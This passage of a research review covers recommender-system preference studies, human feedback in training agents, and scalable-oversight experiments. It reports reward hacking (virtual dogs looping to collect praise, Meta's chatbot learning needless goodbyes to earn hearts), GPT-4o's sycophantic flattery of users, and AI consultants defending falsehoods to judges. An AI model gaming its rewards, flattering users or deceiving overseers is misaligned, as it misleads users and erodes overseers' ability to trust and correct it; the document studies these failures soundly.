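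The opposite results for heavy and light readers come from even smaller groups. Only 17 heavy readers had the cycling order and 16 had the repeating order. By the same rough calculation, chance could produce a difference of up to about 0.7 points between these two groups, and the average difference was 0.59. Three people who each scored three points above the rest would raise the average of a group of 16 by 0.56. Such generous scorers would also raise every genre's scores by a similar amount throughout the session. The heavy readers' results roughly fit this pattern, since their preference for the repeating order was similar across genres and fairly stable over time.

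Scoring habits are a less convincing explanation for the light readers. The cycling order led by 0.94 points on average, more than the margin of about 0.6 for groups of 23 and 22, and the lead grew as the session went on, as it would if light readers were getting bored with repetition. So there is some evidence that light readers tired of repetition, but little that heavy readers enjoyed it.

### What half an hour of paid reading can show

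The experiment that Liu and colleagues call a field test was a paid session of less than 30 minutes. Participants earned $7.50, had to spend at least ten seconds on each comic, and answered questions such as how many characters it contained. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely read 50 comics at a time and that boredom may have affected the ratings. Unlike users of an app, participants who got bored had to carry on to get paid.

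The researchers also chose comics because most people have no strong prior preferences about them. They expected recommendations to influence preferences less in music, where tastes are already established. Choosing comics was a sensible way to look for change, but the experiment probably exaggerates how much preferences change in general as a result.

A rating can also change without any change in taste. Someone who always likes variety will rate a family comic lower after nine other family comics than after a mixture of genres. The average reward for family comics then falls, which violates the bandit algorithm's assumption that this average is fixed, just as a change in taste would. But the distinction matters to a designer, because an algorithm that accounted for the preference for variety could satisfy it by rotating genres.

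One counterexample is enough to disprove the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed, and there is better evidence for one than the results from these 78 people. Liu and colleagues cite psychology and marketing research on hedonic decline, the fall in enjoyment when people consume the same thing repeatedly. Their experiment adds a plausible example from a bandit task, but it can't show how quickly enjoyment falls in ordinary use, where people choose when to start and stop.

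### What people watch and what they say they want

Participants in the comics experiment reported how much they enjoyed each strip. Recommender systems in use have far more users, but companies mostly have to infer what people want from their behavior, such as watching a video to the end or pressing a reaction button under a chatbot's answer.

Some companies treat what users do as nearly the same as what they prefer. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender system used by Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Its developers trained the system on users' behaviour, correcting watch time for the length of each video, and called this "preference alignment". The main success they report is that users spent more time in the app, up 0.467 percent on the main version and 0.741 percent on a lighter one. These gains are evidence of better alignment only if people want whatever keeps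 them watching.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 users, they collected ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking, which predicts what a user will react to or linger on, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like these.

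Overall, people valued the tweets picked by Twitter's engagement-based ranking slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the political tweets it picked less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were much angrier. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for political content, the feed that increased time spent was not the one people said they preferred.

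Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. It contained less anger, but the tweets it left out were mainly those from users' political opponents and those attacking users' own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, so a real feed might turn out differently.

The audit used real feeds but not ordinary browsing. Participants answered questions about every tweet, including ones they might normally scroll past, which the researchers acknowledge is a problem for ecological validity. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured that gap with a toy task. Participants divided coins between types of content to show what they wanted to see, and they had one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. The study recorded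 a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving it at most one coin. What people do in a minute with an unfamiliar feed may reflect curiosity more than habit, so this method might misjudge the size of the gap in daily use.

The gap also appears when platforms survey people as they browse. Facebook asked users how well a video matched their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), when the company's earlier rules identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 percent. Meta also reports that in a live test with more than ten million users, ranking videos with that model increased both high survey ratings and total engagement by about 5 percent.

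What people say they want also depends on the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a large video feed about individual videos. Knowing whether a user expected to return for similar posts raised the accuracy of predicting their return the next day from 78 to 83 percent. Answers about whether the video matched their interests or had been worth their time did not measurably improve the prediction. A company could optimize for the answers to any of these questions and truthfully say it had optimized for stated preferences, but the resulting feeds could differ.

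### When tastes and feeds change together

In the comics experiment, the researchers fixed the order in advance, so they knew what each person would see. A real recommender system keeps adjusting to its users. If someone starts watching different videos, their tastes may have changed, or the system may have learned something about tastes they already had.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which a video platform showed randomly selected users, between 1 and 5 a.m., clips of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that it supplied more once the campaign revealed their interest.

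On this account, the users' preferences stayed the same and the system's estimate of them changed. The researchers support this with records showing that feeds later shifted towards related content. But a new interest in celebrities would also have led the system to show more of them, so it is hard to rule out some change in taste. Someone who saw only the viewing records could easily confuse the two explanations.

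The strongest evidence for stable preferences comes from a much larger experiment in India. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalized feeds of two million users of a video platform with randomly chosen posts, and compared them with six million users whose feeds stayed the same. Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27 percent fewer "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts about India's Muslim minority. They shared only 20 percent fewer, because they had become more likely to share each one they saw. Those who had previously seen few toxic posts now saw about 13 a month instead of 10, but did not share more.

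Kalra concludes that behaviour is largely resistant to change and depends mainly on existing tastes. The mathematical model behind part of that conclusion assumes fixed preferences, so it can't prove that they are fixed. The sharing data are more persuasive, because a month of different posts did little to change what people shared. Political hostility is probably a more settled taste than a preference for one comic strip over another, so this result doesn't contradict the comics experiment. Time on the platform also fell by 35 percent, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps, an option the paid comic readers didn't have.

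An experiment on X found more movement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 11.7 percent followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had previously used it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to.

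Political opinions are not the same as enjoyment, but following an account is a choice about what to see, and here that choice depended on what the system had shown before. This kind of change differs from the boredom in the comics experiment, which may fade after a break, because a followed account keeps supplying posts until the user removes it.

There is less evidence about how long such changes take. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users for six months. They cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, and infer that their experiment probably ran long enough to measure the effects that remain after that. The live test by Bakhshi and colleagues lasted 14 days, and they leave for future work how people's intentions change over time. *What News Recommendation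 Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), by the team behind a news recommender built for research, reports little or no known published work on how long an intervention takes to have an effect, or how long the effect lasts.

Developers therefore have good reason to doubt that an option's average reward is fixed, but little guidance on what to assume instead. The comics data suggest that recommenders should show light readers more variety, and perhaps show heavy readers more repetition if that result is real. But even the light readers' decline came from reading ten comics of one genre in a few minutes. A recommender that applied the same rate of decline to someone who reads one comic a day could drop a series the person still enjoys.

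## Praise and punishment in gridworlds and in deployed chatbots

People in the comics experiment rated how much they enjoyed each strip. People who rate an AI agent to train it also want to change what it does next, which can give them a reason to praise mediocre work or criticize decent work. A piano teacher, for example, might praise a beginner for a performance that would be disappointing from an advanced student. If an algorithm treats such feedback as a measure of quality alone, its estimates of quality will be wrong.

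### Training an agent with two keys

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, ignoring any feedback it might earn later. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to look ahead, because an attentive trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it leads. The regret account of the delivery game, which Knox also worked on, relies on a similar idea.

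When nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, their feedback quickly produced decent players but not very good ones. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while most programs that learned from the game's score cleared almost none that early. The best of those programs went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

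A TAMER agent learns nothing when the trainer presses neither key. Knox and Stone chose this rule because a silent trainer may have looked away, or may have been satisfied and stopped training. They also suspected that trainers would expect more as an agent improved, so the same move would earn less approval later, but they didn't test this.

### The same step, praised and punished

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

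The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a roundabout route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that route.

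| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Feedback the advantage predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. This counts against regret as an account of live feedback, because regret compares behaviour with the best available action and so predicts the same criticism for all three dogs.

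MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action by its advantage, which compares it with what the learner usually does:

advantage = value of taking the action − value of the learner's usual behaviour

Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2 points, the roundabout route 5 and the best route 8. Taking the roundabout route has an advantage of 3 for a bad dog that always walks through the green squares, −3 for a good dog that always takes the best route, and 0 for a dog that always takes the roundabout route.

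The experiment only partly supports this account, because people punished the alright dogs even though the dogs' behaviour hadn't changed. Perhaps participants expected two rounds of training to have some effect, and lost patience with a dog that kept making the same mistake. The dogs were following a script, so the feedback could not have changed what they did.

The advantage account also implies that praise should fade once a dog has learned an action, since the action it usually takes has an advantage of zero. A TAMER agent can wrongly treat fading praise as a sign that the action has become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues report that this once caused a robot to unlearn correct behaviour. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and they used it to teach a small robot five behaviours.

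### How praise can teach a dog to walk in circles

A learner can also go wrong by treating praise as something to collect when the trainer meant it as a message. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, using another virtual dog that had to cross a three-by-three-tile garden to reach a house. The correct route follows a path two tiles up and then two tiles right. The other four tiles, at the bottom right, are flowerbeds.

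Suppose the trainer gives one point for each correct step and takes one away for each wrong step. A dog that understands the points as messages can work out the whole route from them. A dog that wants as many points as possible will notice that it can turn off the path just before the house, cross two flowerbed tiles and step back onto the path where it started. The trainer punishes the two steps into the flowers but rewards the step out of them:

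up +1, up +1, right +1, down −1, down −1, left +1 = +2

Going straight home earns four points and ends the round. Walking the loop once before going home earns six. Without a time limit, the dog can earn more by never going home. The trainer could prevent this by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by making the punishments large enough to cancel the rewards.

Ho and colleagues had participants give feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs and asked them which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would find worthwhile. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop a dog would find worth repeating, according to the participants' own answers. Sixteen people tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have earned treats by pacing back and forth. In a follow-up with 80 people, describing the feedback as purely physical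 or purely verbal made no measurable difference.

In two further experiments, the dog improved according to a script and then walked the six-step loop. Each step could earn from −1 to 1. The loop earned an average of 0.67 after two days of perfect behaviour in one experiment and 0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero, after seven days in the other. People kept rewarding correct steps, but less generously over time, so patient trainers might eventually remove this loop by accident.

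Finally, Ho and colleagues had people train virtual dogs that actually learned from their feedback. They ran three experiments with 180 people each, one of them with a virtual child instead of a dog. Some learners treated feedback as messages about the target behaviour, while others maximized the total reward. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they had much more success getting the first kind to the house, because the reward maximizers kept exploiting the rewards along the way. The reward maximizers' trainers could see this happening, but they reduced those rewards no more than the other trainers did.

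Among the reward maximizers, learners that planned ahead were less likely to complete the task than learners that formed habits by trial and error. The planners were better at finding the loops. This is the paper's most worrying result for alignment, because a more capable learner can end up further from what its trainer wants while receiving the same kind of feedback.

It is less certain whether message-reading learners are generally easier to train. For *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at one end. The dog started next to the door and had to learn to head for it from every tile, so trainers had to make it move away from the door before they could teach it to return.

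| How the dog learned | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Ignored future rewards, mostly replaced old feedback with new | 47–51% |
| Gave future rewards a large weight | 22–25% |
| Read feedback as messages, added it all up | 30–33% |
| Read feedback as messages, averaged it all | 26–27% |

As in the garden, dogs that looked ahead to future rewards were harder to train, but the message-reading dogs did only slightly better than these far-sighted ones. The dog that averaged its feedback also ignored future rewards, and it differed from the most successful dog only in how long old feedback counted. Counting old feedback for longer is a handicap when the trainer has to reverse earlier instructions. The ranking of learners therefore depended on the task, even though both tasks were dog-training games, and Chuang and colleagues doubt how far their results generalize.

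Short-sighted learners also have a drawback, since they need guidance at every step. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) explain that a learner that seeks long-term reward requires less work from the trainer when it works, but is harder to design.

### Bargaining with an AI in training

In the dog experiments, everyone knew they were training something. Lauren Treiman and two colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis tested whether that knowledge changes how people behave. They used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, published in 2024, with roughly 200 to 300 participants each and payouts of $1 to $6.

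Participants who learned that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game were more likely than others to seek a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained the AI.

It isn't clear why. Participants may have wanted to teach the AI to be fair, but the researchers did not ask about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair.

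An AI trained on these choices would learn a stricter standard of fairness than people apply in ordinary bargaining. That would be a mistake in a model meant to predict human bargainers, but possibly an improvement in one meant to bargain fairly. Participants also made their own decisions about money rather than rating an AI's work. Someone who taps a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer may not be thinking about training.

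### A heart on one message in a thousand

Chatbot companies can collect far more feedback than any laboratory. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on the heart emojis users can attach to its messages. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to remain active in their second week. Thumbs-up reactions were less strongly associated with remaining active.

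Users put hearts on about 0.1 percent of messages. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages, labeled by whether each had received a heart, to predict the chance that a message would get one.

This reward model treats silence differently from TAMER. It learns from every message without a heart, so types of answers that people find useful but rarely react to will get low scores. For example, it gave low scores to some appropriate refusals because users seldom give refusals a heart. It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

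The model predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users. Few toy studies can offer such a direct check against behaviour in use. But developers had not directly optimized any of those ten versions for hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen if they did.

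Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. They also rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3).

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
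| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. With the larger weight, it also started ending conversations for no reason, with messages like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so training made the chatbot say it more often.

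Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking with the smaller weight, but that seems too favorable. The share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled, and this version asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, as did the version with the larger weight.

The increase in hearts with the smaller weight is also less certain than its reported p-value of 0.034 suggests. Each version answered at least a million prompts, but at a rate of 0.1 percent, the baseline received only about 1,000 hearts and the version with the smaller weight about 1,100. The p-value was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user can leave many hearts. As with the comics ratings, the correct margin of error is probably wider. The 28 percent increase is probably too large to be due to chance, even with a wider margin.

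The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4 percent and 16 percent, but these percentages mean little because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average differences of 0.07 and 0.25 suggest that the baseline's answers would win about 52 percent of comparisons against the version with the smaller weight and 56 percent against the version with the larger weight. Helpfulness did fall, but only modestly, at least according to the model that scores it.

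### Why optimization changes what feedback is worth

The reward model for hearts still predicted them reasonably well under optimization. Its average prediction rose by 18 percent with the smaller weight and 33 percent with the larger, both within the margins of error around the observed increases. The problem was mostly with hearts as a measure, since people give them for a warm farewell as well as for a good answer.

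Before training, fewer than one chatbot reply in a hundred contained "bye", so a bonus for goodbyes had almost no effect on the average rating. Researchers who only collected ratings could reasonably have treated the bonus as noise.

Training can turn a small bias into a large one. Meta's procedure generated four replies to each prompt and trained the chatbot on the one it selected by score. Suppose one reply in 100 includes a needless goodbye, the scoring always favours it, and the chatbot learns to imitate the selected replies perfectly. The chance that at least one of four replies contains a goodbye is:

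1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

After one round, 3.9 percent of replies would therefore include a goodbye. The same calculation gives about 15 percent after a second round and 47 percent after a third. Meta's chatbot said goodbye far less often than this, because its training also rewarded helpfulness and safety and penalized large departures from the original model.

The small studies established that people's feedback does not simply measure quality, and this held in a deployed chatbot. But the studies put little or no optimization pressure on the feedback. MacGlashan's dogs followed a script. Some of Ho's dogs did maximize their rewards, but they had only nine tiles on which to find a loophole, and each learned from one person for ten short rounds. A language model can vary the tone, length, flattery and many other features of its replies, and it can learn from a million messages. No one could have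 predicted from the garden task that a chatbot would learn to say goodbye.

The mechanism was also different. The dog went wrong because it looked ahead and found a way to collect praise repeatedly. Meta's training scored one reply at a time, much as TAMER does, so making the learner short-sighted would not have prevented the goodbyes. A far-sighted chatbot might instead have prolonged conversations to collect more hearts.

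### Character chatbots trained for engagement

Another group at Meta relied less on users' reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward because they found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried five kinds of reaction, including hearts, but kept only two for selecting training examples: a thumbs-up, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

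Annotators comparing answers can also reward superficial features. Nie and colleagues worried that their reward model would learn to favour answers for their length or number of emojis, which can correlate with quality without causing it, so they filtered the pairs of answers by how much they differed in length and emoji count. They also asked annotators to flag stock phrases that recurred across conversations, one of the most frequent faults they saw.

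After each release, the team collected new conversations and rebuilt part of its training data from them. This makes sense given the dog experiments, in which participants praised or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. If users' expectations also change as a chatbot improves, their reactions to an old version may not reliably predict how they would judge a new one.

In week-long A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how broadly people engaged and 19.4 percent in how deeply. Engagement was the stated goal, so the method worked by that standard. But like watch time for recommended videos, engagement doesn't measure whether the conversations were good for the people having them.

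The two Meta projects also show that a chatbot's behavior depends on which user reaction the company rewards. Hearts often came at the end of a conversation, so rewarding them encouraged goodbyes. Rewarding a reply when the user continues the conversation can train the chatbot to keep people talking. Someone who gets a complete answer and leaves satisfied may give neither signal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

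OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a more public failure. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with the GPT‑4o update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together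 they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- Offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.
- A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.
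- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and now says that decision was wrong. After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

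The two accounts contain no measurements of how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update, or of how a version without the thumbs reward behaved. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, and several things had changed at once. Meta's experiment is better evidence that optimizing for users' reactions can distort a chatbot, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The GPT-4o case is more useful for showing how such a distortion can get past a company's checks.

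One reason is that thumbs-up ratings were part of both the update's training signal and the A/B test's measures of success. If people give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, a more agreeable model will do well on both. Testing more users would only have measured the same approval more precisely. The test had real users asking their own questions, so it had far more ecological validity than a gridworld task with a dog, but its results still supported the wrong decision about releasing the model.

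OpenAI's testers noticed something that its metrics did not capture, and the company has since said it will block releases on the basis of such impressions even when A/B tests look good. But OpenAI does not say in its accounts how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell how reliable such warnings are, or whether OpenAI should have trusted this one.

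OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. A simple toy task would have a user confidently state something false, then check whether the model agrees. It couldn't show how people respond to a flattering chatbot over months of use, but it could detect flattery without relying on whether users liked the responses.

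## Quiz and reading tasks as tests of overseeing a stronger AI

A test for flattery is easy to score because the tester picks a claim they know to be false. People who oversee an AI more capable than themselves won't always know which claims are false. If an AI recommends an operation or says that software is secure, the person who has to approve its answer may not be able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

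To score an overseer in an experiment, researchers need the right answers, but if anyone has those answers, humans can still check the AI's work. Researchers usually get around this by withholding the answers from overseers and making them artificially weak.

### Making the judge weaker than the AI

One method is to give the AI information that the judge cannot see. Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The AI can read the story, while the judge sees only the question and whatever the AI quotes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applied the same method to claims about COVID-19. The AI systems could cite scientific articles, and people judged whether each claim was true without seeing those articles.

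Researchers can also use questions on subjects the judge doesn't know, such as surgery, contract law or the artificial language Lojban. The judge may then have all the information the AI is given but lack the knowledge to understand it.

Someone who hasn't read a story can still understand a quotation from it, so an honest adviser only has to find the right passage. But someone who knows no surgery may read every relevant fact and still not know which one matters. Overseeing an advanced AI is probably closer to the surgery example, because the AI's work may be fully visible but too difficult to follow.

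### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, training AI systems to win debates should push them towards the truth, even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

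Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends one of two answers to the judge. The researcher assigns the answer, which is right half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, because a consultant with the wrong answer deliberately defends a falsehood, which a chatbot trained on human approval might only drift into doing.

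In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would have given anyway. A judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 50 percent in consultancy, but in open consultancy the same judge matches the AI's own accuracy, say 90 percent. Consultancy is therefore a much easier baseline for an oversight method to beat than open consultancy.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. But developers don't tell chatbots to defend wrong answers half the time, so open consultancy matches everyday use more closely. Assigning sides is still useful because it lets researchers study how judges cope with an AI arguing for a falsehood, and it produces enough wrong answers to measure how often judges catch them.

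### Early successes

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried out a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The AI must be better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. Participants try to get good answers from the AI without expert help. Experts then judge the answers, or researchers check them against an answer key.

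Each participant answered 100 questions. Some answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers school, university and professional subjects. Others answered reading questions from QuALITY, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. On their own, participants got 57 percent of the exam questions and 49 percent of the reading questions right. When they could question a chatbot, they scored up to 36 percentage points higher than they did on their own, and about 10 points higher than the chatbot alone.

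The results come from only eight people. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each because that person had outscored the chatbot without help. Excluding them makes sense in a study of overseers who know less than the AI, but it made a small sample smaller.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read, and debaters could back up their arguments with short, verified quotations. Judges decided when to stop, and the researchers scored them with this rule:

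score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 80 percent benefits from another round only if it raises that probability to about 83 percent. The penalty for each extra round represents the limited time a real overseer would have.

Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. In 52 percent of consultancy mistakes, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46 percent of debate mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The researchers infer that more skilled arguers would make debate work better and consultancy work worse.

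That inference rests on human debaters, who stood in for future AI systems. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage over consultancy. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to appear.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had more success with AI debaters. Its judges had not read the stories either. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent and AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

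Some of these gains may depend on hiding the story from judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. This suggests that debate helped partly by showing judges the right quotation, which would be little help to an overseer who has all the evidence but can't understand it.

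### Overseeing an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Confirmation bias*. They used open consultancy and told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants guessed, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Before the conversation, half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

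Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55 percent to 71 percent, but people would have scored 75 percent by always accepting its original answer. People who read both arguments scored 73 percent and those who did not scored 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments raised accuracy on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. If the arguments made no difference on the other questions, an overall gain of four points would mean a gain of about 16 points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong.

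Each participant faced one such question, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model happened to support the right answer, so participants had no error to catch. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Those 40 did exercise real oversight, but they were only about one in five of the 192 participants. They also relied on the model's inconsistency, a weakness better models may not have, since an overseer can't find contradictions in the replies of a model that is consistently wrong.

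The second study gave overseers better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions and earned at least $840 each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75 percent of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research points written by GPT-4.

The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73 percent of the time, and people without it were right 74 percent of the time. Specialists thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert to something useful, so a better list might have worked. Ten other people who did research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73 percent, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment.

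More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of later participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms one claim in the AI's argument may take that as support for its conclusion.

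Their explanation is plausible, but everyone in the main experiment saw the AI's answer before searching. Some questions may have led people to misleading web pages even without it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to search with or without the AI's answer and compare their results on the questions the AI got wrong.

The team also looked into why participants in the 2022 experiment outperformed their chatbot. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People may therefore have answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

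Such a strategy can work surprisingly well. Suppose someone knows 40 percent of the answers and guesses among four options on the others, which gives them 55 percent alone. The AI is right 65 percent of the time on every kind of question. By deferring whenever they are unsure, they would score:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79 percent

They beat the AI by 14 points without evaluating any of its arguments, but their advantage disappears once the AI knows everything they know.

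The message counts are only indirect evidence for this account, because people may also have longer conversations about harder questions. The pattern didn't appear on the reading questions, so the account doesn't explain the improvement there. Still, the account is a good reason not to treat a human-AI team's success on a quiz as proof that people can spot a stronger AI's mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. No study appears to have tested debate or consultancy with professionals doing their own jobs, so there is little realistic evidence to compare with the results from toy tasks.

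### How the error rate can decide the verdict

An aid that makes people more sceptical can lead them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found this trade-off with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Adding an opponent to open consultancy made the judges more accurate when the adviser was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Recchia and colleagues did not find this drop in accuracy with human judges.

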